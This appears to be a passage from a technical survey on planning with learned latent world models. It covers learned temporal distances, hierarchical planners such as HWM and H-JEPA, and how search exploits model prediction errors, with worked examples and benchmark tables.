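Suppose the recordings contain ten trips from state A to state B. One took 5 steps, and nine took 25 because the agent wandered. A network that learns the average gap predicts a distance of 23 steps, even though B is at most 5 steps away. The learned costs for frozen world models in the previous section have the same weakness. Steccanella and colleagues instead treat each recorded gap as an upper bound on the distance. An earlier method by two of them keeps the squared error but adds a penalty, with weight $w$, when the predicted distance exceeds the gap. For the ten trips, the prediction that minimizes this loss is 14 steps with $w = 10$ and 6.6 with $w = 100$.

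Random-walk distances can even rank pairs of states in the wrong order. If the edge between two ordinary nodes in one of the five-node rooms is removed, the shortest path between them becomes 2 steps and their commute time is 26.7. The two ends of the edge that connects the rooms are 1 step apart, but their commute time is 40 because a random walk rarely crosses that edge.

OGBench compares long and short recordings from the same maze. In the large AntMaze, contrastive RL fell from 83% success with long recordings to 11% with short ones. No short episode links distant places, so the encoder never receives two such places as a positive pair. QRL can in principle join separate episodes through the triangle inequality, and it kept most of its success in the giant PointMaze, falling from 68% to 50%, but it dropped from 75% to 18% in the large AntMaze. ALPS did not lose any success in either maze.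 *Learning Temporal Distances* (2024) derives a quasimetric from contrastive estimates, so its distances satisfy the triangle inequality, but Steccanella and colleagues point out that they still reflect the policy that collected the data.

Learning shortest-path distances has its own drawback, because a single false link can make many distances wrong. In the corridor with the key and the door, suppose the encoder represents only the agent's cell. One recorded agent carried the key from cell 3 to the door in two steps, so the shortest recorded gap is 2, even though an agent in cell 3 without the key needs six steps. A method that averages over recordings would at least give a number between 2 and 6.

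No method here can learn a distance through places that the recordings never visit, because a connection the agent never used looks the same in the data as no connection. If the recorded agent never crossed between the two five-node rooms, the graph splits in two, a second eigenvalue becomes zero and the commute time between the rooms is infinite. QRL's objective places no limit on the distance between the rooms and pushes them ever farther apart. RC-aux labels states from different episodes as unreachable, even if they are one step apart.

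Wide coverage in the training data can make up for poor behaviour. OGBench includes recordings of an ant that moves with so much random noise that it rarely makes deliberate progress, but it covers much of the maze. ALPS, trained on these recordings, solved 90% of the problems in the large maze, while none of the six methods it was compared with solved more than 10%.

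## Planning at several time scales

A flat planner searches over individual actions at a single time scale. A better cost function makes that search easier, but a plan for a distant goal still contains many actions. A hierarchical planner has an upper level that plans in large units, such as "fetch the key" and "go to the door", and a lower level that works out the individual steps. In 2026 several groups built hierarchical planners on latent world models, and these reached goals that the flat versions could not, although a better cost function can produce part of the same improvement.

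### Options, macro-actions and subgoals

The standard definition of a large unit of behaviour is the option, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh defined in 1999 and which recent papers often call a skill. An option consists of a set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy that chooses actions while it runs, and a rule for when it ends. In the corridor with the key and the door, "fetch the key" could start anywhere the agent lacks the key, always step left, and end when the agent has the key. "Go to the door" could start anywhere the agent has the key, always step right, and end at the door. An agent in cell 5 without the key is eight steps from the reward, and there are 256 sequences of eight steps. With the two options, it makes only two decisions. An MDP whose choices can last different numbers of steps, as options can, is called a semi-MDP.

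An option has its own policy, so it can react to what happens along the way. A macro-action, as the latent planners below use the term, is only a short vector that represents a sequence of primitive actions. The upper level's predictor takes this vector as a rough description of what the agent will do over the next stretch of time. A subgoal is an intermediate state that the upper level sets as a target for the lower level.

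Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced Director in 2022, combining subgoals with a world model learned from images. A manager network proposes a subgoal in latent space, and a worker network has a fixed number of steps to reach it. Both are policies that learn from rewards, so Director learns particular tasks and cannot simply plan toward a new goal image. Huang, Freed and Choset also point out in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) that Director's world model predicts one step at a time and trains separately from the hierarchy, so its latent representation does not depend on how many steps the worker has. In Gürtler and Martius's *Long-Horizon Planning with Predictable Skills* (2025), the agent instead learns skills whose outcomes a model can predict, then plans over sequences of them.

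### What a coarser time scale changes

In the two-room floor plan, only one of about 1.1 trillion 20-step action sequences reaches the goal. If the planner knows that it has to pass through the doorway, which is exactly halfway, it can search for a ten-step path to the doorway and, after arriving, for a ten-step path to the goal. Each search covers about 1.05 million sequences, for a total of about 2.1 million.

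The subgoal also corrects the planner's objective. Minimizing straight-line distance to the goal discourages the planner from going to the doorway. With the doorway as a subgoal, every step of the correct route shortens the straight-line distance to the current target, first the doorway and then the goal, so a simple planner can use that distance for each half of the trip.

An upper-level planner can find the doorway by using a model that predicts ten steps at a time. This model can reach the goal in two predictions. If the planner scores only the last predicted state, the middle state's distance from the goal doesn't affect the score. That middle state is the doorway, and the lower planner receives it as a subgoal.

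The same difficulty arises when a robot arm has to move a cup. The goal image shows the cup in its new place, perhaps with the gripper next to it. Moving the gripper straight to that place makes the camera image more like the goal image but leaves the cup behind. The arm must first go to the cup, which usually makes the camera image less like the goal image.

Fewer predictions also leave fewer chances for errors to accumulate. Models that predict several steps ahead at once, such as Fast-LeWorldModel, share this advantage, but their planners still search over primitive actions.

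### HWM: two time scales in one latent space

HWM, which *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) introduced in April 2026, adds an upper level to an existing latent world model. Training has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary world model, with an encoder and a predictor for primitive actions. This becomes the lower level.
2. Choose several moments in a recorded episode as waypoints, either at random or at fixed intervals. A small network, the action encoder, compresses all the actions between two waypoints into one macro-action.
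3. Train a second predictor to take the latent state at one waypoint and a macro-action and return the latent state at the next waypoint. Its error also trains the action encoder, so a macro-action comes to hold whatever helps predict where the agent ends up.

Planning runs from the top down. Let $F^{(2)}$ be the upper predictor, $F^{(1)}$ the lower one, $z_1$ the current latent state and $z_g$ the goal's. The upper level searches for the macro-actions $l_1, \dots, l_H$ that minimise

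$$\lVert z_g - F^{(2)}(l_{1:H};\, z_1) \rVert_1$$

The best sequence passes through $H$ predicted states. The first of them, $\tilde z_1$, becomes the subgoal, and the lower level searches for the primitive actions that minimise

$$\lVert \tilde z_1 - F^{(1)}(a_{1:h};\, z_1) \rVert_1$$

The agent executes the first part of this plan, and then both levels plan again from a new image. Both levels use the same latent space, so the lower level can use a state that the upper level predicted directly as its goal.

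Motor commands have known limits, but an arbitrary vector in a learned macro-action space may not correspond to anything the agent can do. HWM therefore stores the last 4,096 macro-actions from training, starts its search around their average, and keeps each component between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the stored values.

The researchers added an upper level to DINO-WM on Push-T, PLDM on mazes with layouts absent from its training data, and V-JEPA 2-AC on a real Franka robot arm. The table gives success rates in percent.

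| Task | Flat planner | HWM |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T, goal offset 25 | 84 | 89 |
| Push-T, goal offset 50 | 55 | 78 |
| Push-T, goal offset 75 | 17 | 61 |
| Maze, goal 5–8 cells away | 100 | 100 |
| Maze, goal 9–12 cells away | 84 | 95 |
| Maze, goal 13–16 cells away | 44 | 83 |
| Robot, pick and place a cup | 0 | 70 |
| Robot, pick and place a box | 0 | 60 |
| Robot, open or close a drawer | 30 | 70 |

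The gap between the hierarchical and flat planners widens with distance on Push-T and in the mazes. On Push-T, the hierarchy's extra parameters do not explain the gap. Enlarging the flat model from 44 to 98 million parameters, slightly more than the hierarchy has, lowered its success from 55% to 35% at offset 50 and from 17% to 15% at offset 75. In the hardest mazes, enlarging the flat planner raised its success from 44% to 63%, so the hierarchy's gain there may be nearer 20 percentage points than 39.

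A control experiment explains the robot results, which are the most striking. In each pick-and-place problem, the flat planner aimed first at a supplied image of the gripper at the object, then at the goal. Its success rose from 0% to 80% for both the cup and the box, the same as HWM achieved with these images. The world model could therefore already predict the necessary movements, and the flat planner had failed because it had no intermediate target. However, each rate comes from only ten combinations of start and goal, with five attempts each. Attempts at the same combination mostly ended the same way, so the 50 attempts provide little more evidence than ten independent tests.

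On the robot data, the lower model needs up to 16 steps to predict two seconds ahead, while the upper model needs one. The lower model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the upper model was more accurate beyond about 1.5 seconds. In the mazes, the flat planner rolled its model forward up to 250 steps per plan, while the upper level needed at most 47.

Compressing the actions matters as much as covering more time. When the maze planner's upper level searched over sequences of primitive actions, it succeeded on 37% of the hardest mazes, compared with 83% when it used learned macro-actions of eight numbers. On the robot, macro-actions of four numbers worked best. Smaller ones could not express a valid plan. With much larger ones, the upper level found valid plans whose subgoals the lower level could not reach, because reaching them also required moving away first. Limiting the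 size makes the upper level more likely to choose subgoals that the lower level can approach directly.

The time between waypoints also has to suit the task. In the hardest mazes, the method succeeded 50% of the time with waypoints 6 steps apart, 55% with 8, and between 75% and 78% with 10 to 14. At the two shorter spacings it did no better than the flat planner, which succeeded 63% of the time, although the paper describes the method as robust to this choice.

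### H-JEPA: a latent space for each level

In HWM, a subgoal is a complete latent state, with every detail that the lower level needs for control. For a four-legged robot in a maze, the subgoal specifies the angle of each leg as well as the robot's position, although only the position matters for getting around the maze. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each level its own latent space.

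The bottom level of H-JEPA is LeWorldModel. Each higher level has its own action encoder, predictor and state encoder, which turns the latent state from the level below into a new one. A step at level 1 covers five environment steps, and this number doubles at each higher level, to 10, 20 and 40. Every level uses the same training loss as LeWorldModel. All levels train at once, so the encoders below are also adjusted to reduce prediction errors at the top.

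The top level plans toward the goal in its own space, and its first predicted state becomes the subgoal for the level below. That level has to compare its own predictions with a target from a different space, so it passes them through the upper encoder first. With two levels, the lower planner minimises

$$\lVert E^{(2)}(\hat z^{(1)}) - \tilde z^{(2)} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat z^{(1)}$ is its own prediction and $\tilde z^{(2)}$ is the subgoal. If $E^{(2)}$ has discarded the angles of the legs, the robot can arrive in any pose as long as the position is right. All levels search by gradient descent instead of CEM.

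Zhang and colleagues tested up to four levels on 50 problems in each of four environments, with three training seeds. In AntMaze, the start and goal were about 82 steps apart. Success rates are percentages.

| Planner | AntMaze | Cube | FourRoom | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, flat | 18.0 | 32.0 | 40.7 | 40.0 |
| H-JEPA, 2 levels | 39.3 | 47.3 | 81.3 | 45.3 |
| H-JEPA, 3 levels | 73.3 | 60.0 | 96.0 | 17.3 |
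| H-JEPA, 4 levels | 63.3 | 55.3 | 80.0 | 0.7 |

To find out what the separate latent spaces contribute, the researchers also used the same code, data and settings to train an HWM-style version in which every level shares one latent space. This version beat the flat planner in all four environments, so planning at several time scales helps even without separate spaces. Three-level H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as the HWM-style version on AntMaze, did moderately better on Cube, and was about equal on FourRoom and Push-T.

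Subgoals also give the lower planner a more reliable signal. In recordings of an expert crossing the AntMaze, the flat planner's distance to the final goal often stalled or rose. Its rank correlation with time was −0.48, where −1 would mean a steady fall. For the distance to the next subgoal, the correlation was −0.94.

### What the upper levels forget

The loss has no terms for legs or positions. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to recover physical quantities from each level's latent state. In AntMaze, position stayed easy to recover at every level, while the body's pose and speed became harder to recover at higher levels. In FourRoom, a second dot moves smoothly but teleports every 35 steps on average. The upper levels gradually lost information about the second dot but kept information about the agent's own.

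This follows from what each level has to predict. A walking robot's legs cycle many times while its position hardly changes, so their pose is hard to predict 20 steps ahead. The second dot is easy to predict until it teleports, and a longer prediction is more likely to include a teleport. Each encoder can lower its error by dropping what it cannot predict at its own time scale, just as LeWorldModel drops a dot that jumps at random.

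The effect depends on the environment. Zhang and colleagues measured how fast each quantity typically varies and took the ratio of the fastest to the slowest. In FourRoom, AntMaze and a simulated humanoid, the ratio was between 3.1 and 12.7, and the second level lost information about the fast quantity. In Push-T, Cube and DROID, a collection of real robot recordings, it was only 1.2 to 1.6, and the second level kept nearly all the information. Six environments are few, and fast movements can be easy to predict if they are regular, but the results suggest that separate spaces help most with locomotion. When a gripper moves a cube, the two move at similar speeds, and the planner needs information about both.

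On Push-T, success fell to 17.3% with three levels and 0.7% with four, despite HWM's shared space. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is a shortage of training data. Deeper models need longer training examples, at least 61 steps for three levels and 121 for four, and Push-T episodes average about 125 steps. The three-level model therefore received 58% as many examples per pass through the data as the flat model, and the four-level model received 14%.

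The results suggest two different failures. The three-level model solved 30.7% of the problems when planning with its bottom level alone, more than with the full hierarchy, so the upper levels were giving the bottom level bad subgoals. The four-level model's bottom level solved only 1.3% by itself, so training all the levels together had damaged even the short-range model. Adding a level to a frozen LeWorldModel, which cannot damage the bottom level, also failed.

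The levels also benefit from different data. In a separate AntMaze experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained each level of a two-level planner on its own set of recordings. The planner solved 67% of the problems when the bottom level learned from erratic exploration and the upper level from purposeful walks. Swapping the two sets reduced success to 2%, and training both levels on the same recordings gave at most 54%. When all the recordings were exploratory, adding a second level did not help, with 11% success compared with 18% for a flat planner. Random wandering gives the upper level little to learn about where a long stretch of behaviour leads.

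H-JEPA has not yet controlled a real robot. On the DROID recordings, the two-level version planned arm paths that were closer to the human operator's path than those of the flat planner or the HWM-style version. In the simulated Cube task, however, most plans that scored well on this measure still failed to grasp the cube. The DROID models also needed an inverse dynamics loss because the background changes from one recording to the next.

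### When longer skills permit a coarser state

Huang and colleagues, whose paper appeared in November 2026, prove a related result about bisimulation. They define it over skills instead of primitive actions and call this version a temporally abstract bisimulation. Two states may share a class only if the same skills are available in both and each skill $z$ collects the same expected discounted reward from both. Each skill must also have the same discounted chance of ending in every class $C$:

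$$K_\gamma(C \mid s, z) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\tau}\, \mathbf{1}\{s' \in C\} \;\big|\; s, z\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the state in which the skill ends and $\tau$ is the number of steps the skill takes. An agent that plans over the classes still finds the best policy among those that use only the given skills.

According to their main theorem, if the longer skills are all the sequences of $m$ shorter ones, the coarsest valid grouping for the longer skills is at least as coarse as for the shorter ones. It may be no coarser, though. In the corridor, primitive actions require eight classes. Suppose the agent can instead choose any sequence of four steps. Going left once and then right three times collects the key from N2 (cell 2, no key) but not from N3, so N2 and N3 still need separate classes. Other sequences separate the rest, so all eight classes remain.

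The state gets simpler if the agent has only two skills, "left four times" and "right four times". From any cell without the key, going left four times takes the agent to cell 1 with the key, because the agent stays put once it hits the wall. Going right four times without the key always ends at the locked door, so N2 to N5 behave identically and merge into one class. With a discount factor of 0.9, the four combinations with the key remain separate because the reward arrives after different numbers of steps, which gives five classes in total. Without discounting, those four also merge, leaving only "no key" and "key". This is the same two-class state that misled the five-step planner earlier, but it predicts the outcomes of these two skills correctly.

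The simplification lowers the value of N2 from 0.66 to 0.48, the same as that of N5, because the shortest route from N2 to the reward takes five steps and the two skills together take eight. N2 is closer to the key than N5, but the skills make the two equivalent by not using this advantage. The theorem guarantees optimality only among plans made of the available skills, so it does not rule out this loss.

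Huang and colleagues also train a model that learns the skills and the abstract state together, and prove that a perfect solution of its training objective is a temporally abstract bisimulation. The proof assumes that the model can match the data exactly. Their encoder adds a fixed amount of noise, as VIBES does, so the model can probably match the data only approximately.

They tested the theory by varying the noise, since more noise leaves fewer bits in the state. They trained models with skills of 5, 10, 16 and 20 steps on two simulated mazes. With enough bits, all the skill lengths did about equally well. As the number of bits fell, success dropped first for the shortest skills and last for the longest. In the AntMaze, a 20-step model with 56 bits predicted the ant's position better than a 5-step model with 121 bits, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 compared with 0.90. At equal numbers of bits,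 the longer skills left less information about joint angles and speeds in the state. H-JEPA discarded the same information without any rewards, so the long time scale is probably responsible in both cases.

On six OGBench tasks, where the agent received positions and joint readings, the method averaged 60.0% success with no value function. Of the seven methods compared, it came second to HIQL in both average success (HIQL reached 71.3%) and average rank (2.8 against 2.3). It did best on the medium PointMaze, with 95%, and scored 25% on the single-cube task, where an ordinary value-learning method scored 68%. ALPS, which plans a route over clusters of states, beat it on four of the five mazes, including the large AntMaze, by 93% to 49%. Without its route, ALPS did worse than the method on all five. Long skills therefore don't replace planning a route when the maze is large.

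### Separate spaces and other sources of subgoals

*Beyond a Single Latent Space* (Zhao, Yue et al., 2026) introduces Dual-WM, a model with a design close to H-JEPA's. It has two latent spaces, and its upper encoder takes a short series of lower-level states as input instead of a single state. Dual-WM plans a route in the upper space, follows it with primitive actions, and then switches to matching the goal in the lower space. It switches because two states that look the same at the upper level can differ in details that decide whether the task is complete. Dual-WM also pushes the macro-actions toward a standard Gaussian distribution, so that CEM's random samples resemble the macro-actions from training.

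At a goal offset of 100 steps, Dual-WM averaged 69.5% success over five tasks, compared with 38.6% for LeWorldModel. On Push-T, it reached 41% at that offset, compared with 31% for HWM. In TwoRoom, the only task where the two designs were compared, separate spaces gave 93% success and a shared space gave 47%.

Some groups have replaced the upper level's search with a network that proposes subgoals directly. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (2026) trains such a network on top of HWM's frozen models. Upper-level planning for a batch of 50 problems took less than one second, down from 26 to 1,964 seconds. The whole evaluation ran only 1.3 to 4.4 times faster because the lower level still has to search.

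*FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen et al., 2026) also plans without a goal image. Its subgoal network learns from videos of people or programs performing a task, without recorded actions. At test time, the network takes the current image and, where there are several tasks, a short instruction, and predicts the next latent state to aim for. FF-JEPA then uses a frozen world model to find actions that reach that state. On Push-T, tabletop robot tasks and navigation by a four-legged robot, it beat both flat and hierarchical planners that aim at a goal image, especially over long distances. The comparison favours FF-JEPA in one respect, because its demonstrations show how to reach the goal and a goal image does not.

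### Hierarchy compared with a better flat cost

A hierarchy changes the search, the length of the rollouts and often the space in which the planner measures distance, so its gains could come mostly from the change of space. Yu and Ye tested this by keeping LeWorldModel flat and replacing only its cost with Time-to-Goal, their learned measure of which of two states is closer in time. On the same test problems in H-JEPA's four environments, the flat planner averaged 63.0% and the best H-JEPA, which has three levels, averaged 61.7%. Time-to-Goal adds 0.18 million parameters to the flat model, while the three-level hierarchy adds 21.6 million.

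The average scores of H-JEPA and Time-to-Goal are too close to separate the two methods, but their results on individual tasks differ widely. H-JEPA is well ahead on AntMaze (73.3% to 58.7%) and FourRoom (96.0% to 78.7%), and the two score about the same on Cube. Time-to-Goal has the higher average because of Push-T, where it scored 51.3% and H-JEPA's three-level hierarchy scored 17.3%. With the best number of levels for each task, H-JEPA would average 68.7%, but that choice is made using the test results.

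Zhang and colleagues also separated the effect of measuring distance in a more abstract space from the effect of planning at several levels. They planned with the bottom level alone but measured the distance to the goal in one of the upper spaces. With the three-level FourRoom model, this raised success from 43.3% to 71.3%, and the full hierarchy reached 96.0%, so the more abstract distance accounts for about half of the gain there. On AntMaze, the same change gave at most 22.0% with the three-level model, compared with 73.3% for the full hierarchy. On Push-T and Cube, where the upper levels discard little information, measuring distance there did not help.

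Dual-WM's lower level, planning alone, averaged about 57% at an offset of 100, compared with LeWorldModel's 38.6%. Adding the upper level raised the average to 69.5%. More of the improvement therefore came from training the lower level on rollouts of several steps than from the hierarchy. The split varies by task. On Push-T, the lower level alone did no better than LeWorldModel, and the whole gain of about 21 points came from the upper level.

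Yu and Ye's comparison covers only moderate distances. Their flat planner could predict the whole route in a single rollout because it predicted 115 steps ahead in AntMaze and FourRoom, where the goals were about 80 steps away, and 75 steps ahead on Push-T, where they were 75 steps away. For goals several hundred steps away, a flat planner would need much longer rollouts or would have to rely on its learned cost function at states far from the goal, where Time-to-Goal ordered only about two thirds of the AntMaze pairs correctly. The two approaches could be combined by having an upper level use the same cost function over its shorter chain of predictions.

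## Searches that exploit errors in the learned model

Planners that use one time scale and planners that use several both execute the plan with the lowest predicted cost. That prediction can be low because the plan is good or because the model underestimates its cost. The more plans a search tries, the more likely it is to find one whose cost the model underestimates. Extra search can therefore lower the predicted cost while the executed plan gets no better, or even gets worse.

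### Optimism

To measure this, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, execute a plan $a$ in the simulator, encode the image that results and compute the cost from that. The predicted cost differs from this true cost by the optimism $\epsilon(a)$:

$$C_{\text{pred}}(a) = C_{\text{true}}(a) - \epsilon(a)$$

A planner that uses gradient descent changes the actions in the direction

$$\nabla \epsilon(a) - \nabla C_{\text{true}}(a)$$

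The first term is the gradient of the model's optimism, the amount by which it underestimates a plan's cost. Following this term makes the model more wrong, while following the second improves the real outcome. The first term is zero if the model underestimates every plan's cost by the same amount. But a small error can have a steep slope: an optimism of $0.1\sin(100a)$ never exceeds 0.1, yet its gradient reaches 10.

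Planners that sample don't use gradients, but drawing more samples can still make their plans worse. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 possible plans have true costs spread evenly between 5 and 10, which the model predicts exactly. The remaining plan has a true cost of 20 and a predicted cost of 0. A search over 100 random plans has about a 10% chance of including such a plan, and the plan it executes has an average true cost of 6.5. A search over 9,000 plans almost certainly includes one, so it executes a plan with a true cost of 20. The model's average error over all plans is 0.02, so a test on typical plans would show almost no error.

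*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the executed plan is worse than the best candidate by at most twice the largest cost error among the candidates. The average error on recorded data gives no such guarantee, because candidate plans reach states that the recordings don't contain. The paper's claim that only underestimates do harm is a little too strong, because its own inequality includes the amount by which the model overestimates the cost of the best plan, which can keep the search from choosing that plan.

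### Ninety steps of gradient search

Liu and colleagues measured optimism, the executed error minus the predicted error, in AntMaze with a frozen three-level H-JEPA, which plans by gradient descent at every level. At 720 moments during planning, they saved the simulator's state and executed the plan that the search had reached after 0, 10, 30 and 90 steps. The executed error, meaning the squared latent distance between the state reached and the target, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. Optimism rose from 8.6 to 16.7 over the search, so the final plans had a predicted error of only about 6.7.

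They also tested how well the same frozen model ranks plans from each of several sources. At each of 300 saved states, they executed eight plans from each source and compared the predicted ranking with the real one. Picking at random would find the best of the eight plans 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the eight plans | Rank correlation | Best plan picked | Executed error of the picked plan | Mean optimism |
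|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-JEPA's gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recordings that start from similar states | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The model ranked recorded action sequences usefully, but it ranked its own search results no better than chance. Some of that drop would happen with any model, because each search result is already the plan with the lowest predicted cost in its own search, so the predicted costs differ little. The optimism of 17.4 for search results, compared with 1.9 for recordings, is clearer evidence that the search exploited errors. The model's ranking was best on the recordings, but the plan it picked from them was the worst, because Liu and colleagues chose the recordings for their starting state and not for where they led.

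Each search begins from random actions, so repeated runs give different results. Three runs on the same 50 tasks solved 68%, 80% and 68%, an average of 72%. Together they solved 92%, so the frozen model was good enough for at least 46 of the 50 tasks, and single runs missed many of these because of the search. Three runs with an independent 72% chance on every task would together solve about 98%, so some tasks were harder than others. Starting the bottom-level search from five times as many action sequences did not help, and average success was 70%. Failed attempts placed 2.3% of their top-level subgoals inside walls, compared with 0.9% in successful attempts.

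### Using the model only to compare plans

CriticJEPA takes its candidate plans from a trained network instead of a long search. The network learns from recorded action sequences to generate the actions that led from a starting state to the state actually reached. During planning, the goal or subgoal takes the place of the state reached. The network generates 100 plans per level (200 at the top), the frozen model rolls each one out once, and the planner picks the one with the lowest predicted cost.

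A second version improves a smaller set of proposals with five gradient steps before picking. To keep each plan $a$ near its proposal $a_{\text{prop}}$, it minimises

$$C_{\text{pred}}(a) + \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\lVert a - a_{\text{prop}} \rVert^2$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the plan and $\lambda = 0.1$. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three trained world models.

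| Task | H-JEPA's search | One proposal, no ranking | Best of many proposals | Five gradient steps, then best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, 3 levels | 67.6 | 44.7 | 78.7 | 89.1 |
| Push-T, 2 levels | 43.3 | 34.7 | 52.0 | 57.3 |
| Push-T, 3 levels | 9.3 | 18.0 | 18.7 | 22.7 |
| Cube, 2 levels | 49.3 | 100 | 100 | 92.0 |
| Cube, 3 levels | 48.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| FourRoom, 3 levels | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

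On AntMaze, ranking the proposals with the world model adds 34 points over using a single proposal, and H-JEPA's search needs 26 times as much planning computation as the five-step version. On Cube and FourRoom, the world model adds nothing because a network that imitates recorded behaviour already solves every problem. H-JEPA's success rates on AntMaze and Cube are somewhat lower here than the 73.3% and 60.0% that Zhang and colleagues reported, but most of the gains would remain if those figures were used instead. Refining for longer than two gradient steps didn't help. With one AntMaze model, success was 84.0% without gradient steps, 94.7% after two and 90.7% after twenty.

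*Skill-JEPA* (2026) reports a similar pattern for LeWorldModel. Its planners search over skills learned from data instead of searching over raw actions. With the same 9,000 model evaluations per decision, skills did better in 15 of 16 combinations of task and planner. For goals 80 steps away, one of the best planners was also the simplest, drawing a single batch of skills and keeping the best sample without refining it. It solved 77% of problems on Cube, 76% on Reacher and 94% on TwoRoom.

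### Adding an upper level to a frozen LeWorldModel

A hierarchical planner gives the search more room to exploit model errors unless, like HWM, it keeps its macro-actions within the range seen in training. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added an HWM-style upper level to a frozen LeWorldModel and at first let CEM search the macro-actions freely. The table gives success rates (%) on Push-T for three goal offsets.

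| Planner | 25 | 50 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat LeWorldModel | 94.0 | 52.7 | 18.0 |
| Upper level, free search | 89.3 | 38.7 | 15.3 |
| Upper level, search near recorded macro-actions | 88.7 | 48.7 | 32.7 |
| The same, with all subgoals set at the start | 70.7 | 64.0 | 22.0 |

The upper level made planning worse at every offset when its search was unconstrained. The lower level reached 73.3% at offset 50 when Caselli and colleagues gave it true future states from the recordings as subgoals, so it was not the main problem.

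With the recorded macro-actions, the upper model's squared error was 0.081 for the predicted intermediate state and 0.216 for the predicted end point. With the macro-actions that CEM chose, the errors were 0.347 and 0.011. CEM's choices made the end-point error about 20 times smaller and the intermediate error about four times larger. The planning cost depends only on the end point, but the lower level receives only the intermediate state.

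The remedy starts CEM from macro-action sequences encoded from recordings and searches only for adjustments to them. In staged execution, the upper level plans a list of subgoals once at the start, and the lower level works through it. Staged execution with free search reached 42.0% at offset 50, so most of the improvement to 64.0% came from restricting the search. At offset 75, staged execution did worse than regular replanning, probably because the planner could not correct a bad list.

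For each figure, Caselli and colleagues tested several planner settings and reported the best result, so the gains may be somewhat inflated. Free search is not always harmful. On Cube at offset 75, it reached 66.7%, compared with 69.3% for the restricted search and 53.3% for the flat planner.

### Sampling planners and gradient planners

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) measured optimism in planning with DINO-WM on PointMaze. Optimism grew as the search went on under gradient descent but stayed near zero under CEM.

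CEM is probably less prone to exploiting model errors because it executes the average of many good candidates, which cancels most of their extremes. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared CEM with NG, which also samples but executes the single candidate with the lowest predicted cost. Both planners chose one action for every five steps and repeated it, which makes large movements easy to sample. On 24 Push-T problems, 35.4% of NG's five-step movements fell outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% of CEM's. NG's plans had a median predicted cost of 0.132 and a median real cost of 0.535, while CEM's had 0.075 and 0.081. NG solved 6 of the problems and CEM solved 21. However, averaging did not protect CEM in the macro-action space of *Mind the Gap*.

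Gradient planners are still attractive because they need far fewer rollouts than CEM. Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of retraining DINO-WM for gradient planning:

- They executed the planner's own plans in the simulator and trained the model on the results. Success stayed at 76% on Push-T and 80% on Wall, and rose from 68% to 88% on PointMaze. Optimism did not shrink.
- They added small disturbances to the latent states and actions during training, chosen to increase the prediction error as much as possible. Success rose to 92% on Push-T, 96% on Wall and 98% on PointMaze. CEM reached 92%, 82% and 92%, and took about ten times as long.

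The second method makes the predicted cost change more smoothly with the actions. Its success is consistent with the gradient formula, in which the slope of the error matters more than its size. It also suggests that collecting more data from the states a planner visits is not always enough.

### Scoring a goal by its likelihood

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, replace the rollout and the distance with an estimate of how likely the goal is under a plan. They train the predictor as a denoiser. It receives the current state, a sequence of actions and a noisy version of the latent state that followed, and learns to recover the clean one. To score a plan $a$, they add noise to the goal's latent state $g$ and measure how badly the denoiser recovers it:

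$$E(a \mid g) = \sum_{\tau} \lambda_\tau\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(g_\tau, \tau \mid c, a) - g \rVert^2$$

Here $g_\tau$ is the goal with noise of level $\tau$, $c$ is the current context and $\lambda_\tau$ is a weight. With suitable weights, $E$ is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the goal. At the highest noise level, $g_\tau$ contains no information about the goal, so the best denoiser returns the average future, and $E$ becomes the usual squared distance.

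The lower noise levels help when a plan can have several outcomes. Suppose plan A leads to position 0 or 10 with equal chance, plan B always leads to 6, and the goal is 10. Plan A's average outcome is 5, so its squared distance to the goal is 25, compared with 16 for plan B. A planner that minimizes this distance picks B, although only A can reach the goal. Hu and colleagues built a Wall task like this, in which only one of two doors is open and the agent can't see which. Their planner reached 86% of the goals, compared with 38% for DINO-WM. On the standard Wall and Push-T tasks, where actions determine the outcome, it did about as well as DINO-WM but planned four to nine times faster.

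On a real robot arm, it completed 85 of 100 trials from a goal image, compared with 60 for a distance-based planner trained on the same data. Its range is limited, though. When the goal was two seconds away, a model trained to predict half a second ahead ranked a demonstrated action no better than chance, while a model trained to predict two seconds ahead ranked it near the top. CEM still minimises a learned function here, so it can in principle find plans with a falsely low score.

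### Telling the causes of failure apart

Planning can fail because of too little search, a bad cost function, ordinary prediction error, or a search that exploits errors in the model. Researchers can tell these causes apart by computing the cost of the same plans from both predicted and real outcomes, and by including a plan they know works.

| Cause | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Too little search | The known solution has a lower predicted cost than every plan the search tried |
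| Bad cost | The cost ranks plans poorly even when computed from their real outcomes |
| Plain prediction error | The cost ranks real outcomes well, but ranks predictions poorly even for recorded plans |
| Exploited errors | The cost ranks predictions for recorded plans usefully but not those for the search's own plans, and optimism grows with more search |

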